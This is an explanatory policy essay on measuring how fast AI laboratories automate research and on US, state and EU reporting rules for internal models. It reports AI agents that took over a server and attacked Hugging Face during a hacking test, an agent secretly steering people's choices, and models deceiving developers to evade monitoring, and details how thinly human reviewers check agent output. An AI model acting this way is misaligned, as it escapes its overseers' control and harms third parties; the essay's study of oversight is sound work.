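The argument matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall AI progress as a threshold in its assessment of risks from automated research. In April the company estimated that reaching this threshold would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it was observing. Redwood Research's formula puts the required uplift at only 5.3-fold. If the staff were right about their own speed and Redwood Research was right about the formula, Anthropic was already close to the threshold in March, but if uplift was nearer 1.5-fold, it was still well short. To tell which, a government would need a clearer question, a larger sample and some objective data on how staff use their time. Later evidence does point to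 a real acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

### Compute and spending

How a company divides its compute is harder to dispute than its employees' impressions of progress. Engineers already track it closely, because large training runs need months of planning and chips are expensive. Chan and colleagues suggest dividing the total among pretraining, post-training, experiments, testing, agents that work for the company, and services for customers. If the internal agents' share grew while the customers' share did not, AI would probably be doing more of the research. Comparing the two shares also helps to separate automation from ordinary business growth.

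Anthropic published a simpler breakdown of its research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. About 12 per cent went to AI-driven research and about 6 per cent to safety work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose this measure partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

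Safety's 6 per cent share of compute may understate its share of Anthropic's research effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. The figures also cover only one week, so a big training run that started or finished that week could have changed every percentage without any change in the company's priorities.

Data over several weeks can reveal more, as OpenAI's September report shows. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the next week, compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An official who received figures for the restricted model alone would have concluded that research had slowed sharply, even though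 the total had hardly changed.

Spending is a cruder measure. Chan and colleagues define the *capital share* as the fraction of research and development spending, including salaries, that goes to compute. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies can calculate it easily because they already keep such accounts for tax purposes. But the share also rises for other reasons, such as higher compute prices. A laboratory that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80 per cent. If the price of compute rose by half, the share would reach 86 per cent with no additional automation.

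Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction. As AI takes over more of the work, researchers may become more valuable while some essential tasks still need them. A laboratory could therefore keep hiring almost until it no longer needed researchers.

### How much people still check

A government needs to know both how fast research is moving and whether anyone can keep up with it. Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. Software checks the agents' actions in advance and can block dangerous ones. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions.

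A second system examines finished work and flags one or two records in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculated from these figures that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, so people review about one in every one to two million. They estimated that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of sessions with OpenAI's coding agents reached a human reviewer.

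These percentages cover only a special review for dangerous behaviour. They leave out the ordinary checking that engineers do when they read an agent's code or redirect it, so people may still see some of the other 99.99 per cent. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses what they do wrong.

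Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest testing the whole system by planting faults. Testers would put a hidden weakness into some code, for example, and record how often both the software and the human reviewers missed it. American airport security already does this by showing false images of weapons on screeners' X-ray displays. AI companies have let outsiders test their monitoring software this way, but none has published a similar test of the people who review what the software flags. Such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

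They would also measure how long it takes to stop a problem. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. An average response time could hide how badly the system would cope with a sudden rush of flags. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably bring in more reviewers in an emergency.

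Chan and colleagues propose two other checks. A laboratory could check a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, count the defects, and compare work that people had reviewed with work they hadn't. It could also list what agents may do without permission, such as starting a training run or changing production code. The list would be easy to compile, but staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. In 86 per cent of cases in one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring. A laboratory could test how well its managers review proposals by mixing bad ones with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones they reject.

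### Comparing companies and gaming the figures

OpenAI's 46 per cent and Anthropic's 76 per cent are not directly comparable, because the companies sorted tasks differently, used different judges and had different rules for human help. Most of the published numbers have the same problem. The table gives a rough judgement of which could be made comparable, and how a company could change each figure without changing its research.

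| Measure | Comparison between companies | Ways to shift the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Poor, because codebases and tracing methods differ | Include or exclude scripts and generated files |
| Share of research led by AI | Possible with one task list and an outside judge | Add a human approval step so that tasks drop a level |
| Success on internal tasks | Poor, though each company's own trend is useful | Give agents easier tasks; leave out unclear results |
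| Staff estimates of uplift | Possible if one outsider asks every company the same question | Choose the wording or the respondents |
| Division of compute | Fairly good with shared categories | Relabel research as product work; pick a convenient week |
| Capital share of spending | Good, because standard tax definitions exist | Move costs between budgets |
| Human review | Poor as a percentage, better as a planted-fault test | Have staff approve more items without reading them |

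The measures that are easiest to compare are the least informative about speed. Capital share has a standard definition but indicates very little about how good the research is. Success on real tasks is much closer to what a government wants to know, but measuring it depends on hundreds of judgements inside the company. Asking for both would help, because a company that understated how much its agents were doing would have trouble explaining why they were using a growing share of its compute.

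While reporting is voluntary, companies have an incentive to report high figures, which can impress investors and recruits. Legal consequences would change that incentive, as they would for pretraining loss. Chan and colleagues expect that a company might understate automation if it feared government intervention, and the second row of the table shows how easily it could do so. They suggest having outside organisations run the staff surveys and collect other data by a standard method. They also warn that most of these measurements lag behind events, so there may be much less time left to respond by the time an index shows that AI has taken over a kind of research.

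## What must laboratories already tell governments?

Laboratories can keep nearly all of these measurements to themselves. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to report how fast its methods are improving or how much of its research is done by AI. Existing reporting duties cover catastrophic risk, accidents and products about to go on sale. They give governments some information about internal models, but usually late and in summary.

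### The 2023 reporting rule

The United States came closest to monitoring the training process itself under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. It covered any company developing, or intending to develop, a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute. GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, had probably taken about a fifth of that, so the order set rules for models that did not exist yet. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

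Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Developing a model was enough to trigger the reporting duty, so it applied even to models that the company never meant to sell.

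After a pilot survey, the department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finalised the rule. Quarterly reports would have listed the largest training runs, some of them before they began, but would have contained little information about algorithmic progress.

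### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to reach this threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

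This revenue test could leave out a laboratory that monitors would want to watch. Safe Superintelligence had not released a model by mid-2026 and presumably earns very little. However much compute it used, it would probably not count as large, and it would not have to tell the state about its internal models unless something went badly wrong.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased models from theft, assess the risks of using models internally, and review those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they make a new model available to others. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and explain how much outside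 evaluators contributed.

The law comes closest to monitoring by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and explains in writing. Companies file it through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also offers to members of the public for reporting incidents. The office may show the summaries only to staff who need them. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but it has no such provision for these summaries.

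The summaries need only cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Faster research is not on the list, so a laboratory whose models had doubled the pace of its research could leave that out and still send a truthful summary, provided it judged that none of these risks had grown.

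Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
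- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the best model in the world, and the company would have no duty to report the theft under this part of the law until somebody got hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents had certainly got around its controls, but they did it during a test of their hacking ability. Lawyers could argue about whether that test was "designed to elicit" such behaviour, whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just exploited its mistakes, and whether catastrophic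 risk had materially increased.

When California sued OpenAI over the attack, the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. But the older laws let prosecutors act without first proving that the attack met one of the four definitions.

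SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who noticed that pretraining had suddenly sped up would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, and sudden progress isn't illegal. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting duties, but only from large developers.

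### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so laboratories have no duties under it yet. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT compare the amended act with SB 53 clause by clause and find much of the wording almost identical, including the provision on quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

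The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over a server. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But New York officials would have received a warning only if OpenAI had decided that the discovery met the definition of an incident.

New York also adds a register of large developers, which must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The office will know which companies it supervises, but not which models they have. It may also miss models used only elsewhere, because the act covers only those "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". According to Kwon and Casper, the act has no whistleblower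 protections like California's.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties for such models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

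A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. Since companies plan large runs months ahead, notice could be due before training ends. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. If the office asks, the provider must supply documents that include the training compute, the length of training and the main design choices. Officials could use these documents and test scores to estimate roughly how much more efficient a company's methods had become between two models, which is the closest any of these laws comes to monitoring algorithmic progress.

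The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model when they put it on the market. They also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes.

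Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model that only the laboratory's own staff use. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls the question open. The simplest argument against coverage is that the Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them "on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't supplied it to anyone.

Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most working internal models because they are used as part of AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. The Act applies to a system when a provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use" in the EU. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Laboratory staff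 rarely use a bare model, because they need to connect it to code, data and tools.

Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A laboratory could rely on the exemption, and the AI Office could cite the statement on systemic risk in reply. The office could also argue that a model which writes much of the code for the next product is essential to that product. Recitals guide judges but create no duties by themselves, so only the courts can settle the dispute.

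Laboratories could try to claim two other exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers models built to study safety, for example, but not the use of AI to speed up work on commercial models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. This exemption is harder to claim once hundreds of engineers rely on a model every day. "Own use" also has to take place in the EU. Use by staff in Dublin or Paris would presumably qualify, but a model used only in a San Francisco office might not.

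The dispute matters most for models that never go on sale, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. If a company later sells a model in Europe, the Code's commitment to assess risks throughout the model's life also covers the months before release. Even if the AI Office clearly won the dispute, it might get less information than it hoped for because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, the office would mainly see the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level, and reports of any serious incidents.

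### Washington's voluntary system

Federal agencies have mostly had to rely on laboratories' voluntary cooperation. CAISI, a federal centre, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These agreements concern models being prepared for release.

Executive Order 14409 followed in June and added a process for giving the government early access to a "covered frontier model". The order did not define that term and left the details to a framework due on 1 August. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the process would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find dangers.

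The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. People briefed on those meetings told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that it excludes open models and that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, so a company outside the process could not look up whether the government expected to hear from it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer at that point, including which models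 the framework covers.

The administration has also directly restricted who can use a company's models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from providing two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person, including its own employees. Officials had learned that users could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use them again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, according to the America First Policy Institute.

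The legal basis for this was doubtful. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a user has only potential access to answers a model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said potential access is not enough. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

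The controls changed what "voluntary" meant, although they were not a reporting rule. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model widely only after officials agreed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a law, public rules or a clear route to the courts. The think tank often criticizes the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its argument is persuasive for public releases, because a company that has watched a rival lose its two best products for over two weeks will find it hard to refuse a request. The same pressure does little to make laboratories disclose internal models, and it may even give them a reason to show officials a model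 as late as possible.

The Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), has not created any reporting duties so far. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should respond to rapid AI development. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last could cover what laboratories do with internal models, but the speed of their research is not a separate subject.

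### Models that nobody plans to release

The America First Policy Institute calls the main weakness of the June measures the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order defines the government's access to a model as a period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. If the developer plans no release, the period never begins.

Another clause might close part of this gap. In the Federal Register text, the order allows but does not require developers to ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the definition of a covered frontier model. The NSA would struggle to answer without test results, so the clause could be read as providing for tests of unfinished models. But the order does not specify who would run the tests, or whether "under development" means a half-trained network, a model that staff already use every day, or a product a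 week from launch.

The August framework seems to have settled on a narrow reading. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This timing makes some sense if the aim is to test the product customers will get, but it is a poor way to find out what laboratories can already do.

The export controls had a similar gap. A reportedly leaked copy of Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not mention successors. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. It describes a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5" that foreign employees could have used freely while the government was restricting a weaker model.

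The institute goes too far when it calls undisclosed models "entirely unknown" to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their unreleased models' findings about encryption, and companies with testing agreements talk to federal officials regularly. The institute's narrower point still holds, because a company that said nothing would not break any federal rule described here.

### The rules side by side

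Suppose a laboratory starts a very large training run in January, lets its staff use the model from 1 May, gives it to selected partners on 1 July and sells it worldwide from 1 August. The European Commission should receive a notice early in the year, if the Act already applies to the model. California should receive a summary on the laboratory's next quarterly date, perhaps 30 June, if the laboratory has assessed the risks of internal use. The laboratory should also publish a transparency report on 1 July, because supplying partners normally counts as deployment. Under the 30-day clause, federal agencies would get access on 1 June at the earliest, a month after staff began using the model, and only if the laboratory agreed.

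| Rule and status | Who is covered | What the government gets, and when | Internal models | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and test results; quarterly under a proposed rule | Yes | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Risk summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes, but only catastrophic risk | No |
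| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers active in New York | A registration every two years; quarterly risk summaries; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Yes, but only catastrophic risk | No |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks; a report at market launch; incidents; documents on request | Disputed | Indirectly, from documents on compute and design |
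| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Closed models that pass a classified cyber test | Access for up to 30 days before partners get it | Unclear, and apparently not early ones | No |

All the fixed thresholds also become less effective as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Kwon and Casper focus on problems that even a perfect threshold would not solve. Their January 2026 analysis predates Executive Order 14409 and covers California, New York, the EU and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

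They find that all four leave it unclear when internal use is covered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use, or how much of the company's work depends on it. The federal bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme, but it defines deployment as releasing a model from the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying without complying would therefore not apply to a model kept inside the company.

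Another weakness is that the laws work best for products with clear versions. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February and connects to new tools. By March it might be far more capable, although no single change looked important enough to report. The Code of Practice handles this better than the American laws because it requires new assessments when a model gains tools or runs with more compute, but the company still judges whether a change is material. California's quarterly summaries would eventually cover these changes, perhaps after the model had helped to build its successor.

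Kwon and Casper's last concern is that regulators often need some information before they can use their power to demand more. The federal bill would let the Energy Department ask for code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that a company had trained a large enough model, which the company may have kept secret. This matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are known to be large, but a good deal for a low-profile laboratory with no products.

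Even with well-known companies, officials must take much on trust. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments, not the test results behind them, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries. A large developer that lies to California about catastrophic risk can face a penalty, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is lawful even if it is wrong. If a company reports that its internal models pose no catastrophic risk, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to ask for the evidence.

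## What should a laboratory report, and how quickly?

A law meant to track the pace of AI research would have to specify which companies report, what they report, what triggers a report, and what the government does after reading it. SB 53 does this only for catastrophic risk. Several newer proposals, from people who disagree about many other things, would extend reporting to the research itself.

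Charnock and colleagues list, in a table, questions about models in internal use that a company could answer partly in public and partly in confidence. The America First Policy Institute gives the Trump administration three options: extend the voluntary testing in the June executive order to undisclosed models, require companies to give agencies access to such models, or have companies report regularly on what the models can do.

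*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have laboratories report on the automation of their research in the same way that companies listed on American stock exchanges report on their business. Those companies file accounts every quarter and a short notice within four business days of certain major events. In October the group proposed a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

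Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most ambitious outline for a law on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access), a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, so such a law would probably burden it less than some of its rivals.

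| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Developers whose models do privileged internal work | Capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance | Test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | Public summaries, with details in confidence to regulators and trusted outsiders |
| America First Policy Institute | "Top" companies | The model itself, or its test scores, compute use and vulnerabilities | When a model matches the company's own best, or about monthly | Agencies test models and strengthen networks |
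| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs | How much research AI does and how much people check | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Examinations and stricter reporting |
| Amodei | All frontier companies | Risk assessments and serious incidents | At each start of training or internal deployment | Government may block training, internal use or release |

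All four proposals would have laboratories report on models before anyone outside has seen them. They differ mainly in purpose. The America First Policy Institute wants security agencies to have the best hacking tools before an adversary does. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to know whether research is advancing faster than the rules, and Amodei wants the government to be able to slow it down.

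### Which companies

SB 53's revenue test probably misses laboratories with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid this by counting what a company spends on training instead of what it earns. Under its proposal, reporting duties would also begin when a large training run starts, so a company could not avoid them by never finishing or selling a model.

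Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued for covering developers instead of individual models. A system's capabilities now depend on the model, the software around it and the compute it uses while running, so a list of named models soon becomes incomplete. The case for covering developers is even stronger for algorithmic progress, because a better training method belongs to the company and improves every model it builds afterwards.

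Requiring reports from only a few companies keeps the burden low but leaves gaps. Amodei argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A small firm with an unusually efficient method could reach a dangerous capability on less than 10^26 FLOP. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Until then, firms above a tenth of the threshold could file a short yearly declaration of their training compute and scores on a common test, which would help the regulator notice such a firm with little extra work.

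### What to include

Charnock and colleagues ask how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, what share of its internal computing the internal models use, how long they run without human direction, and what they are not allowed to do. They ask for scores on tests relevant to automating research, such as RE-Bench (research engineering) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software). Companies already publish such scores when they release a model. They also ask whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors, which few outsiders could find out otherwise.

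Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research. It would use softer estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI replaced, only as a supplement. Companies would also state in each filing whether human oversight is meaningful. That depends on whether people can step in before an agent's output is used in other work, whether the volume leaves them time to check it, and whether they have enough information to judge its safety. A company could have a person approve every change and still fail this test if that person approves 2,000 changes a day.

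The most direct measure of algorithmic progress, how far the compute needed for a fixed test score has fallen, is missing from Charnock and colleagues' table and from the America First Policy Institute's list. The quarterly filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes cover automation, so they could miss it too. If human researchers found another improvement as large as Chinchilla, a laboratory could answer nearly every question in these proposals without mentioning it. Officials would see its test scores rise without knowing whether better methods or more chips were responsible. A monitoring law should explicitly require laboratories to report this figure.

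Numbers also need explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal evidence than a reporting form would collect. Much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A useful report would therefore include a few paragraphs of the company's own interpretation and the name of someone officials can call.

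### Dates or events

One advantage of a fixed schedule is that officials notice when a report is missing. If companies report only after certain events, silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer decided the event didn't count. Regular reports also show gradual change. If a model's score rises by 1 per cent a day, no single day's change stands out, but the score is about 35 per cent higher after 30 days.

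Event-triggered reports are faster, but the event is hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. "Material change", the trigger in Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, could be just as hard to define. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in June, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. These reports would reveal little about the speed of research, because successful research is not an incident.

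The America First Policy Institute's more precise trigger would require a company to disclose a model, at any stage of development, as soon as it equals or beats the company's best existing model on the government's classified test. The company could not avoid this by altering the model slightly or by saying it had no plans to release it. But the test measures hacking, so a model that was much better only at AI research might never trigger a report. A busy laboratory might also produce a new best version every few days, and most of those notices would be worthless. Requiring a minimum improvement over the last *reported* model would remove most of them and still catch slow gains that add up.

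Amodei's triggers, the start of training and the start of internal use, are hard for a laboratory to miss, but they work less well for a model that the laboratory retrains continuously.

A government could also ask laboratories about their plans. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Officials would then learn about a large training run before it began, though nobody could yet know how capable the model would be.

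It is sensible to require both regular reports on fixed dates and notices when certain events occur, as Charnock and colleagues and Americans for Responsible Innovation both do. The notices inform the government quickly, and the next regular report reveals any that the company should have filed but didn't.

### How old the news would be

Suppose companies report every 90 days and have 30 days to prepare each report. A new model can come into use on any day of the period, so on average 45 days remain until the period closes. With the 30 days of preparation, the news is 75 days old when officials receive it. If staff started using the model on the first day of the period, the news is 120 days old. For a reporting period of T days and a preparation time of P days:

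average delay = T/2 + P

longest delay = T + P

The America First Policy Institute roughly estimates that internal models are about two months ahead of public ones. If that means about 60 days pass between first internal use and release, and quarterly reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, the average report would arrive 15 days after the model's release. Officials would learn about a model before the public only if it came into use in the last 30 days of a quarter, which is one in three models.

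| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay | Models reported before a release at 60 days | Models reported before a release at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, 30 to prepare | 75 days | 120 days | One third | None |
| Every 30 days, 30 to prepare | 45 days | 60 days | All, some only just | None |
| Every 30 days, 10 to prepare | 25 days | 40 days | All | Two thirds |
| Four business days after a jump | Under 6 days | 6 days | All | All |

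Going from quarterly to monthly reports shortens the average delay by 30 days, and cutting preparation from 30 days to 10 shortens it by another 20. The last row applies if the company recognises a jump on the day it happens and no public holiday intervenes. If recognising the jump took two weeks of testing, the longest delay would be 20 days.

If progress doubled in speed across the industry, as METR estimates it already has at Anthropic, companies might also release models twice as fast, after 30 days instead of 60, and no quarterly report would arrive in time. If safety testing took as long as before, releases might still come after 60 days. Reports would then be no later relative to release, but a 75-day delay would leave officials unaware of as much progress as a 150-day delay does now. At the rate Chan and colleagues assumed in their calculation of an intelligence explosion, training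 efficiency grows about 1.5-fold in 75 days. At twice that rate, it would grow 2.1-fold. Monthly reports with 10 days of preparation would leave officials behind by the equivalent of 50 days of progress at the present speed, which is still less than with quarterly reports now.

Delays of this size already occur when a cooperative company and an outside reviewer work through a report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic's report followed in August, and METR's review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and a delay of almost four months makes such a warning less useful.

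These calculations depend on a weak estimate of the lead, and some leads are much longer. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, so even a quarterly report would have been useful. If a laboratory never releases a model, such a report might be the only way officials learn about it.

### What the government does with it

A report that arrives in six days is of little use if officials take three months to read it. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to at least $84 million a year and letting the centre advise senior officials directly. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposal to require CAISI tests before release. A developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish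 the tests on time.

Most reports should lead to nothing more than a question or a test. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, a worrying filing can lead the government to examine the company's records and, based on the findings, tighten its reporting duties. The blueprint separately provides for emergency orders to stop work. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Both powers go well beyond monitoring, and a legislature could require reporting without granting either.

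A waiting period would make fast notices more useful. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A notice filed four business days after training ended would give officials at least eight days to ask questions before the model was used for that research. With quarterly reports, officials would normally learn of the model only after the wait had ended. Anthropic calls its waiting period experimental, and no law requires one.

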